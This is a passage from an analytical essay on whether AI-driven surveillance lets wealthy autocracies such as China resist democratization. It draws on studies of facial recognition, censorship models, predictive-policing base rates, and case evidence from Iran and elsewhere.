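Before the treatment, students expected about 44 percent of their residence hall to take part in a protest. Digital monitoring discouraged people almost as much as informers did, with less damage to the university's reputation. It also reduced students' own willingness to protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join.

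This is probably the best evidence that surveillance could keep people from coordinating after a change of leader, which is when rich autocracies should democratize according to Treisman's theory.

The experiment is limited because it concerned a dormitory dispute, which is much less dangerous than a protest against the Communist Party. Its description of informers also emphasized betrayal and trading secrets for favors, which may have made them look worse. Outside the experiment, digital monitoring can also lead to a visit from an officer.

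Xu found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, and online surveillance and censorship increased sharply afterward. In a national survey under way at the time, people interviewed after the explosions were less confident than those interviewed before that they could speak freely or petition the government. They trusted each other just as much. They had a lower opinion of the government, but Xu thinks the accident itself was the likely reason.

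### Which pressures does monitoring weaken?

Monitoring doesn't affect all the pressures that modernization theorists identified in the same way.

| Pressure from development | Likely effect of monitoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can strike and protest | Weaker | Police can find organizers early and respond when a crowd forms, though the workers still have their grievances. |
| Owners and professionals want laws that bind officials | Little change | A ruler can use monitoring to discipline local officials, but it doesn't protect anyone from the ruler. |
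| Owners can move their wealth out of reach | Somewhat weaker | Bank and tax records make money easier to find, unless it is already abroad. |
| Educated people can organize and spread information | Much weaker | They do much of this by phone and online, where software can read it. |
| People want more freedom | Same desire, less action | People who want change stay home if they expect others to. |
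| The economy needs independent thinkers | No relief, perhaps stronger | Monitoring may make skilled people more cautious. |
| Wealthy elites have less to lose from democracy | Little change | Monitoring doesn't reduce the cost of democracy to them, though the ruler can watch them too. |

Monitoring works best against pressures that require people to act together. It does much less to stop what people can do alone, such as moving abroad, investing elsewhere or keeping a new idea to themselves. The case that surveillance breaks the link is therefore weakest on the economy. Police contracts may still have some economic benefits, since Chinese facial-recognition firms that won them went on to develop more commercial products, according to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*.

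Surveillance could also give autocrats an alternative to withholding what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs called coordination goods, such as higher education. An autocrat who can monitor individuals can let millions of people study and use the internet while going after the few who try to organize. But China began expanding its universities before most of the Golden Shield existed, so monitoring can't be the whole reason the party has tolerated the expansion.

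Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, agrees that AI makes it easier to identify and repress opponents, but expects the effect to depend on a country's existing institutions. Strong democracies may be able to pass laws against abuse, while in autocracies AI may strengthen whoever is already in power. Boix also thinks automation could stop poorer countries from industrializing, in which case they would not develop the pressures to liberalize.

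### Richer citizens leave more data

Several of Lipset's measures of development are now sources of surveillance data. Cameras can read a car's license plate, city residents pass cameras every day, and literate people leave messages and posts. A farmer who pays in cash and has no phone is much harder to track. The telephones that spread through Spain under Franco made it easier for people to talk. A smartphone does that too, but it also records where its owner goes.

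Prosperity also helps governments pay for the equipment. Xu cites a count of 350 million surveillance cameras in China in 2018, or one for every four people. Poorer autocracies can buy surveillance technology too. The Chinese company Huawei has supplied it to more than a dozen authoritarian governments, and Uganda's government reportedly used it to hack its opponents' accounts. But people in poor countries produce fewer digital records, so the same software will usually reveal less about them. If so, surveillance should help a ruler more as the country gets richer, while the pressures to liberalize also grow.

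The supply of honest data may not grow in the same way. People who know the police read their messages may stop writing what they think, which would again make radicals harder to find. Xu argues that this gives governments a reason to keep most arrests quiet and publicize only a few as a warning.

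## The case that prediction will fail autocrats

The argument that surveillance protects rich autocracies depends on software being able to find the few people who will organize against the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that software can't do this reliably across a whole population, however good it becomes. They accept that AI helps autocrats with narrower jobs, such as recognizing someone whose photo is already on file, filtering posts with predictable wording or sorting leads for officers to follow up.

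### The cut-off dilemma

A predictive system usually gives each person a score, and the police act on scores above a chosen cut-off. A low cut-off catches most real opponents but also produces many false positives (innocent people flagged as threats). Raising it spares more innocent people but misses more opponents. Better software can reduce both errors, but as long as some innocent people score higher than some opponents, the ruler has to choose which error to accept.

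Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Chinese leaders judge local officials on whether they keep order, so these officials target more people around sensitive moments. If this causes a backlash, Beijing steps in, loosens the controls and tries to repair its image.

Rulers also have to decide how much the software may do alone. If it acts without human review, even a small error rate affects thousands of people in a large country. If an officer must confirm every flag, alerts pile up and the police lose the speed they bought the system for.

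Anastasopoulos and Lian cite rules in force since March 2022 as evidence that Chinese leaders worry about these settings. Large platforms must register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, and update the entry when the algorithm changes. But these rules concern what people see on social media, so they are weak evidence about how the police set cut-offs for suspects.

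### A thousand organizers among ten million people

The dilemma is worse when the base rate is low, meaning that the people the police want to find are a small share of the population. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents are organizers, a base rate of one in 10,000. A tool that correctly classifies 99 percent of organizers and 99 percent of everyone else would flag 990 organizers, but it would also wrongly flag about 100,000 other people.

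| Group the police search | Innocent people the tool gets wrong | Organizers flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million residents, 1,000 of them organizers | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 10 million residents, 1,000 of them organizers | 0.01% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 suspects, 100 of them organizers | 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The tool is equally accurate in the top and bottom rows. It flags 99 percent of organizers and 1 percent of innocent people, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is an organizer by 99. The odds for a random resident start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 101. The odds for a suspect start at 1 to 9 because the police have already narrowed the pool by drawing up a list, and a flag raises them to 11 to 1.

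The middle row shows that a tool with far fewer false positives would give the police a usable list, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. The police could also run everyone flagged in the top row through a second tool that is right 99 percent of the time. If the two tools made unrelated mistakes, about 980 organizers and 1,000 innocent people would remain. In practice, two tools that read the same messages will often misread the same joke, so the improvement would be smaller.

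The police can't reach the middle row just by raising the cut-off, because they would then miss more organizers. Suppose a cut-off that flagged only 0.01 percent of innocents also missed 40 percent of organizers. The police would have 1,600 names, 600 of them correct, and 400 organizers would remain free.

It is also hard for a government to find out how accurate its tool is. If the police detain someone who then never organizes anything, they can't tell whether they made a mistake or prevented a protest.

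So surveillance should work better against an opposition the police already know than against a new one. China's watchlists cover people such as petitioners and past protesters. A student or office worker who has never protested is just one of the 10 million, and economic growth produces many more students and office workers.

### People and officials who know the system

Any tool that learns from past behavior becomes less accurate when people change what they do. In Hong Kong, protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. Other people leave their phones at home, invent new slang or move from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

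Hiding also weakens the opposition. Someone who stays off group chats and leaves their phone at home is harder to track but also has more trouble gathering a crowd, so the police have reduced the threat without identifying anyone.

Officials distort the data too. *Juking the Stats*, an article on Chinese statistics, explains that rulers use economic figures to monitor lower officials, who know this and have a reason to manipulate the numbers. Data on unrest should have the same problem. Local officials may leave incidents out of their reports when Beijing wants stability, or exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But when a SARS-like illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, officials there tried to keep news of it from Beijing and punished a doctor who had warned of it.

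AI could reduce this problem. In an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts says a government could rely on machines instead of people whose incentives differ from its own. Her argument is more convincing for raw data, such as a camera feed that officials in Beijing can watch themselves, than for police reports, case files and anything else local officials type in.

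### The authoritarian data problem

When fear stops people from writing what they think, a model also has few examples of dissent to learn from. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tests it on Chinese censorship. As Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and scored their political sensitivity using a model from a Chinese social media company.

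The AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people write things they normally avoid. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write freely, improved its accuracy significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that data from democracies are therefore valuable to governments that build AI for repression.

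Foreign data are an imperfect substitute for domestic data. Law (*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, 2026) notes that people in China use coded language that is rare on foreign platforms and hard for outsiders to understand. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms to write plainly so that censors can't learn the codes from their posts.

The experiment is from 2023 or earlier, and today's language models learn from text from all over the world, including much criticism of the Chinese government. Chinese companies then train their models to avoid banned topics, which can make the models worse at analyzing political text. Roberts found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. But DeepSeek has published its model, so the police could adapt a copy. Better software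 can therefore largely solve the problem of recognizing dissent that people have expressed in words.

Knowing what silent people think is much harder. A ruler can't learn from any amount of Twitter text how many office workers in Shanghai would join a protest if they thought it was safe. A ruler would need to know this after a change of leader, when an autocracy may fall because people suddenly expect others to turn against it.

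*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that AI could make rulers even more ignorant. If the police train a model on past arrests, it will flag the kinds of people they already suspected, and the new arrests become training data. This happens in democracies too, but journalists, voters and the people affected can object there. Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausible claims rather than tested ones, and Yang's experiment supports only the part about missing data.

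### Health codes, a bank run and blank paper

China's Covid controls are the main example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The government gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. In March 2020 the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that errors in a phone company's location data had put some people in quarantine. People with a red code often got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

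In 2022 a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Depositors protested in July anyway, and the protest ended in violence.

Officials were using the codes against people they could already identify, so the episode was not a failure of prediction. It was damaging because it showed the public that officials could use a public health system to confine people who wanted their savings back.

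In October 2022, banners denouncing the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for censors to detect. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that the movement had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. On December 7, the government announced the biggest easing of Covid rules since the pandemic began. Police also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

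Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as threshold whiplash, but the concept fits only loosely. Health codes scored people's risk of infection, not their politics, and many protesters were angry about lockdowns that better scoring would not have made popular. Economic strain also pushed the government to change course. It eased only the health rules, while political repression became harsher.

The protests are better evidence of the difference between searching a population and identifying individuals. China's surveillance did not stop people from gathering in several cities at once, but the police afterward found even some protesters who had covered their faces.

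### How much do false alarms cost a ruler?

A ruler might accept the false alarms. Jennifer Pan argues in an interview with Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid missing one real threat, even if this leads to mass internment.

The tool flags 100,000 innocent people in the city of 10 million, or 1 percent of the population. If a flag leads to an extra ID check or a warning by phone, most residents will hardly notice. If it leads to detention, the city will need space for 100,000 prisoners, and almost everyone will know someone who has disappeared.

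Pan thinks the backlash depends on how many people suffer. Most people in China may like cameras that seem to reduce street crime and never see their political use, whereas the lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. In Xinjiang, the government detained huge numbers of people, but most belonged to a minority that the rest of the country could ignore.

This is a strong reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian. False alarms limit a ruler who wants to punish harshly across the whole population much more than one who uses mild measures or targets a small group. Roberts adds that more accurate AI may cause less backlash, which could make this kind of control more stable.

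### Can software check its own flags?

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about delays assumes that people have to review the flags. If the tool screened the whole city once a week and an analyst needed an hour to read each flagged person's file, reviewing 101,000 files a week would take about 2,500 full-time analysts. If an AI agent could do the same job for a dollar per file, it would cost about $100,000 a week, which is little for a city of that size.

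Evidence from China shows that people still do much of this work. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a growing market for human censors. Law cites an analysis of leaked documents about the censorship systems China exports, in which AI flags suspicious users and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a commercial Chinese censorship system and found that its decisions differed notably from human censors' decisions. It was better at profiling users and sorting information at scale.

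But AI has improved quickly, and these studies may already understate what it can do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that state surveillance systems already classify text and map social networks, abilities now common in language models. The argument that autocrats lack analysts is probably the weakest part of the case against prediction, and it will become weaker.

Checking by AI agents will remove only some of the errors. An agent can notice that a camera confused two faces or that a threatening message was a song lyric, but it can't confirm a plan that someone has never mentioned to anyone. Officers still have to act on the predictions, and *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) notes that the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk or disobey.

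### Fear of being watched

Surveillance may also work without identifying the right people, because it can deter them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI frightens people more than its abilities justify. They compare it to the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. The inmates cannot tell whether the guard is looking, so they behave as if he always is.

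The base-rate problem hardly matters for deterrence. In the city of 10 million, only about one in 100 people flagged is an organizer, but organizing raises a person's own chance of being flagged from 1 percent to 99 percent, which is a good reason to stay home.

The list deters people only if they expect the police to act on it. Suppose officers can visit only 10,000 of the 101,000 people flagged and choose them at random. An organizer's chance of a visit then falls to about 10 percent. Organizers who don't know that may act as if the risk were 99 percent, so governments and vendors have reason to exaggerate what the technology can do.

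Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and expect it to fail once people see the system make mistakes. They cite research showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make errors. But people who distrust an algorithm's advice may still fear police who act on it, and the risk of being punished by mistake can itself be frightening.

A large protest is more likely than individual errors to make the bluff fail. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, monitoring discouraged people mainly because they expected fewer others to join. A crowd changes that expectation for everyone who hears about it, and the police can't visit everyone at once. Feldstein, in *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, gives Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as places where online protest movements succeeded despite governments' efforts at digital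 control, though he thinks the overall trend still favors governments. Deterrence may therefore keep a country quiet for years and then fail within days, and a ruler who has frightened people into hiding their opinions will get little warning.

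## Does digital surveillance reduce protest?

Police buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble. The cities with the most of it may therefore have the most protests even if it works, and a simple comparison between cities would make it look useless. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found a partial way around this problem for facial recognition in China. (Cao and colleagues' study of censorship software is a different paper with the same title.)

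### Police buy after unrest

The researchers took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

They then searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

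When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next three months. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest and later fell back, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

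### Using the weather as a test

To test whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a cause of unrest that the police couldn't influence. Weather affects how willing people are to protest outdoors and how easily officers can reach them. Extreme weather can also cause hardship that people blame on the government.

The researchers gave an algorithm 18 measurements from weather stations, including rainfall, thunder and visibility, and let it choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone was a poor predictor, but it became useful when combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because good weather only brings people out when they already have something to protest about.

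They then found that weather that favors unrest produced less of it in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the effect of the weather was a quarter smaller, so a season that would normally add eight incidents in a prefecture would add about six. Having more cameras alone made no difference, but where police had bought more of both cameras and facial recognition, the effect shrank by more than half.

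The estimate for facial recognition is imprecise. The true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about half.

Prefectures that bought facial recognition might have had less unrest because they were better run in general. But facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather on unrest. Neither did a prefecture's past unrest. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the result, though police forces that buy facial recognition may be more determined in ways that hiring figures don't capture.

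Facial recognition could weaken the effect of weather on unrest without reducing total unrest. Averaged over all weather, the same estimates imply that one standard deviation more facial recognition was associated with about 6 percent fewer incidents. With all the controls included, the figure is about 1.5 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. These averages may understate the technology's effect, because police buy it in places that have just had unrest.

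Censorship could also bias the results, because the Chinese government controls the press and a city that censors more will appear calmer. The researchers argue that censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, partly because the reports help Beijing monitor local officials. Their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

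Beraja and colleagues warn readers not to conclude yet that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They see AI as one part of the government's power to coerce.

### Within 200 meters of a camera

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China. It compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests, nearly 15 times the number of incidents in *AI-tocracy*.

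Cameras discouraged protest only in the most heavily watched places, and only within about 200 meters. Some protests seem to have moved to spots 200 to 400 meters away. Cameras had no detectable effect beyond 400 meters, and cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests.

Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The researchers think a visible camera makes people careful while they are in front of it, whereas facial recognition lets police identify an organizer and find them before the next protest grows, wherever it is planned.

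The facial recognition finding is a correlation between cities, so it is weaker evidence than the weather test. Cities that can afford the technology may also have better public services or larger police forces. But the finding that cameras do little without software that can identify people is fairly solid, because the two studies used different records of protest and both found it.

It also fits the argument that software finds known opponents more easily than new ones, since police can use faces recorded at a first protest to help prevent a second.

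Officials may benefit from moving a protest even a few hundred meters if that takes the crowd away from the gates of a government building.

### Agents with red armbands

After the software identifies someone, a person usually has to go and talk to them. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024) describes the people who do this in Chinese neighborhoods. Local governments recruit them under titles such as "grid officer" and "ideological guidance officer", and many wear red armbands. They visit residents whom the government considers a threat to stability, record who moves in and out, and try to settle complaints.

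Most of these agents are not formal government employees, and they can lose pay or their jobs if they perform badly. Many neighborhoods give them ten points a month. An agent loses one point for failing to visit a person on the list or keep patrol records, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

In Guo's statistical analysis, agents and cameras both reduced the number of protests, but only agents made it less likely that a complaint would grow into unrest. Unlike a camera, an agent who knows a family can promise to fix the problem or warn them about what will happen if they continue.

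Guo's result for cameras conflicts with the two studies that found no effect across a whole city or prefecture. Guo doesn't report the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell how serious the conflict is. The penalties also give agents a reason to hide disputes instead of settling them.

Some Chinese cities have also begun to track their neighborhood workers digitally. The workers must carry phones that report their location and upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, and his team used 51,611 government contracts to identify these cities and found that they had significantly fewer protests, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown's Population Studies and Training Center.

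Zhang thinks rulers like monitoring their own agents because it costs less than watching everyone and people object to it less. It partly answers Lian's point that the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk. But a photo shows only that an agent visited a street, and the cities that chose to monitor their workers may have been stricter in other ways.

If agents do much of the work of preventing protest, facial recognition will help a government less if it has no such network.

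### Getting used to being watched

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese surveillance pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. People complied more with government rules when surveillance was new, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance didn't restore it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and realized that breaking a rule was less risky than they had feared.

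The result supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's prediction that people will eventually stop fearing a system that seems to see everything. But everyday compliance is different from protest. Most people never organize a protest, whether or not anyone is watching, and someone who has stopped noticing the cameras may be easier to identify.

People also object to some kinds of surveillance much more than others. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments run in China in spring 2023, with 2,133 participants in all. Everyone read that surveillance helps fight crime and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens and suppress dissent, with examples such as officials' misuse of health codes. Participants then rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

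| Kind of monitoring | Average support | Change after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking a phone's location | About 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analyzing messages, searches and purchases | About 2.2 | −0.22 |

Learning about repression slightly reduced support for all four kinds of monitoring, but support for public cameras stayed well on the positive side of the scale. This is convenient for the government, since cameras with facial recognition seem to reduce protest and rely on the kind of monitoring that people mind least.

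Most of the participants were internet users under 40. Opposing something in a survey is also very different from protesting against it. Some people may have been afraid to answer honestly, in which case the real opposition is larger than the survey found.

The government can also raise support for surveillance. In an experiment by Guo, people who read an official message about how surveillance helps to care for children and the elderly rated it nearly one point higher on a seven-point scale. Relative to the scale, that increase is larger than any of the drops in Chen and Zhan's experiments. Many of Guo's respondents didn't think the state would target them, and about 46 percent had no interest in petitions or protests. Few came from regions such as Xinjiang, where people had more reason to worry.

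### Protest in other autocracies

China may be unusual, so it helps to look at other countries. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combines expert ratings of six things that governments do online, including censoring and monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down, into an index for 2000 to 2018. The index excludes street cameras and facial recognition, so the study covers digital control in general and provides little evidence about AI.

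The researchers compared each dictatorship with itself over time, as in the fixed-effects studies of income and democracy. In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of facing at least one protest of 50 or more people. When a government's score rose by one point, slightly more than one standard deviation, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points the following year. A second measure, based on the number of protests, fell by 6 to 10 percent.

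One example is Cambodia, where thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for opposition activity online. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

The Cambodian government also used force against the protesters, which could explain much of the decline. The wider study has the same problem, because state violence tended to rise along with digital repression and the main estimates don't separate their effects.

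### Iran from 2022 to 2026

Iran is a difficult case for the idea that surveillance prevents protest. It had the twelfth-highest average score among 89 dictatorships on the index by Frantz and colleagues, yet it faced protests in every year they studied.

In the summer of 2022, Iranian authorities announced they would use facial recognition in public places, mainly to check how women dressed, according to the investigative journalists of Forbidden Stories. That September, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her for breaking the dress code. Protests spread across the country, and hundreds of people died in the crackdown.

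The government responded with more surveillance. UN News' *Iran protests* (2025) describes an official app called Nazer, which lets approved citizens report women not wearing a headscarf. The authorities also confiscated the SIM cards of human rights activists. In 2025 they deactivated some critics' SIM cards, which cut the critics off from banking. To get the cards back, the critics had to delete posts or publish support for the government.

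None of this prevented a much larger uprising. Protests over the cost of living started in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on December 28, 2025, and soon spread to all 31 provinces, where people began to demand an end to the regime. A Reuters report in Algemeiner, *Iran Rounds Up Thousands in Mass Arrest Campaign After Crushing Unrest* (2026), called the uprising the gravest threat to Iran's rulers in nearly five decades.

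On the evening of January 8, Iran's government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Security forces then fired on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns, according to witnesses in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The next day, the country's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to end the protests "without any restraint".

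Nobody knows how many people died. The government's only figure is 3,117. By mid-February, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted at least 7,002. The Associated Press could not confirm that figure, but its *Deaths from Iran's crackdown on protests has surpassed 7,000, activists say* (2026) notes that the group's counts were accurate in earlier unrest, while the government has undercounted before. *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), a briefing on the country, gives about 12,000 to 20,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* gives 35,000 to 40,000. The killings took place during a communications blackout, so the lower counts probably miss many deaths, and the highest estimates are the hardest to check.

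The violence suppressed the protests, and the briefing lists only one between January 14 and 28. Surveillance became more useful afterward. An activist who tracks the arrests told CBS News that the authorities were using footage from street cameras, shops and drones to follow protesters to their homes and workplaces. By mid-February the police had arrested more than 50,000 people, according to a rights group that the UN investigators consider credible.

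Some protesters had expected this and covered their faces while they sabotaged cameras. The Markaz Review quotes a researcher who believes the authorities used a Russian facial-recognition program called FindFace during the January protests, but nobody has been able to verify the claim.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in Israeli and US airstrikes on February 28, and the regime survived that too. By November, its courts had sentenced at least 121 people to death over the January protests, according to a rights group cited in Rad (2026), *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*.

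The January crackdown was the opposite of the modern way to rule that *Informational Autocrats* described. It also runs against the hope that good surveillance would reduce a government's need for violence. Surveillance helped the Iranian government punish protesters, but the government still resorted to shooting them. Surveillance may even have provoked some of the anger in 2022, because the government used it to enforce a rule that many people hated.

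Iran could have had even more protests without surveillance, and one country's experience can't show whether it would have. Iran also differs from China. The Diplomat (2024) argues that China's system is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organization, and that other governments can't get the same results by buying Chinese equipment. Guo's evidence on neighborhood agents supports this. Iran's economy was also in crisis, so growth and contentment were not discouraging protest.

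### Fewer protests and longer-lived regimes

There is good evidence that facial recognition has reduced local protest in China, though the size of the effect is uncertain. There is much less evidence that digital surveillance helps regimes last longer.

Frantz and colleagues studied whether digital repression was associated with the survival of dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. In an average year, a dictatorship had a 3.7 percent chance of collapsing. The chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower for governments that scored one point higher on digital repression. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-point increase would extend a dictatorship's expected life from 27 years to about 42.

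But the difference was not statistically significant under other standard methods. It also almost disappeared in comparisons of each regime with itself over time. A government that increased its digital repression was no less likely to fall than before. So the difference between regimes may exist only because secure governments can build up digital repression more easily.

The test could easily have missed a real effect, because only 41 regimes collapsed in those years and the effect could be small. Frantz and colleagues found that a one-point rise in digital repression reduces the chance of a protest from 58 percent to about 53 percent, a cut of about 9 percent. Protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell in this period. If a 9 percent cut in protest also meant 9 percent fewer collapses through protest, the yearly risk of collapse would fall from 3.7 percent to roughly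 3.63 percent, and the expected life of a dictatorship would increase by about half a year.

Surveillance would matter more if it could stop the most dangerous protests. If it prevented every collapse through protest and nothing else changed, a dictatorship's expected life would rise from 27 years to about 35. Another 23 percent of collapses came through elections, often as a result of mass protest. If surveillance prevented those too, expected life would rise to about 50 years. The remaining collapses happened in other ways, including coups.

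When a dictatorship collapses, another sometimes replaces it, as in Kyrgyzstan, where one fell in 2005 and the next lasted until 2010. So even a large drop in the rate of collapse would not lower the rate at which countries become democracies by the same amount.

Tunisia and Singapore show how loosely digital repression is linked to a regime's survival. Tunisia's dictatorship had the third-highest score on the index, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Singapore, the clearest case of a rich autocracy that has lasted, scored in the lowest third, and its survival owes little to censoring or shutting down the internet. The index leaves out street cameras, however, so it may understate how closely Singapore's government watches its people.

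Most of the research also predates the current technology. The contract data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019 and the figures on regime collapse end in 2017, several years before Chinese police began using language models to read reports and messages. A ruler gains far more from preventing the rare protest that would have split the army than from preventing a dispute over unpaid wages, but none of these studies can distinguish between the two.

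## Can surveillance prevent the crises in which regimes fall?

Most dictators who lose power lose it to people inside their own regime. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

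Coups have since become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent a few years after the Arab Spring.

Svolik counted leaders, but many regimes outlive their leaders. According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), treating every change of leader as a change of regime makes autocracies look about 50 percent less stable than they are. Counting only democratizations as regime changes makes autocracies seem to last twice as long as they do, which implies that roughly half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

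If conditional modernization theory is right, though, any change of leader is dangerous for a rich autocracy. Surveillance would have to keep the ruler in office or help the regime control what happens after the ruler leaves.

### Rulers' mistakes

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015 to see whether rulers had given up power on purpose. On average, across eight definitions of democratization, they had done so in 23 percent of cases. In 74 percent, rulers or their colleagues had made at least one mistake that helped bring about the change. Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have given the regime a better chance of keeping power.

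The table shows how often each kind of mistake contributed. The last column is a rough judgment of what monitoring could do about it.

| Mistake | Share of democratizations | Would monitoring help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Partly. It can reveal grievances, but spying on officers can also cause them. |
| Violence that provokes more opposition | 22% | Yes, if police arrest organizers early and never face a crowd. |
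| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Only if the ruler learns what people really think. |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% | A little |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% | Hardly |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% | Partly |
| Refusing concessions that would have calmed people | 13% | Partly. The ruler still has to be willing to concede. |
| Too little repression, surveillance or censorship | 12% | Yes |
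| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | A little |
| Choosing a leader who opened up the regime or defended it badly | 8% | Rarely |

Mistakes are easier to see afterward. Treisman's list also includes only regimes that opened up, so it can't show how often rulers made the same mistakes and survived. The judgments seem fairly consistent, though, since a research assistant who separately assessed 14 of the cases blamed mistakes in the same 12 as Treisman.

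Half of the democratizations involved two or more mistakes. A ruler whose surveillance prevented one of them might still have fallen because of another.

### Death and succession

Monitoring can protect a ruler from assassins but can't prevent death from old age. It might help the ruler choose an heir by revealing what the candidates say in private.

Information of this kind has not always helped. Franco thought he had left his regime "tied up, and well tied". He had noticed the dangerous ambition of a young official, Adolfo Suárez, but let him rise anyway, and Suárez dismantled the dictatorship as prime minister. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev's main patron was Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for 15 years and had better files on Soviet officials than almost anyone. But the files couldn't have revealed a plan to dismantle the system, because Gorbachev wanted to strengthen the Communist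 Party when he took over.

Surveillance could be more useful after the ruler dies, when officials are deciding whom to support. But rivals for power will also fight over who controls it. When Stalin died in March 1953, his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, was one of the most powerful men in the Soviet Union. His rivals feared what he could do with the police, and had the army arrest him that June.

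### Coups

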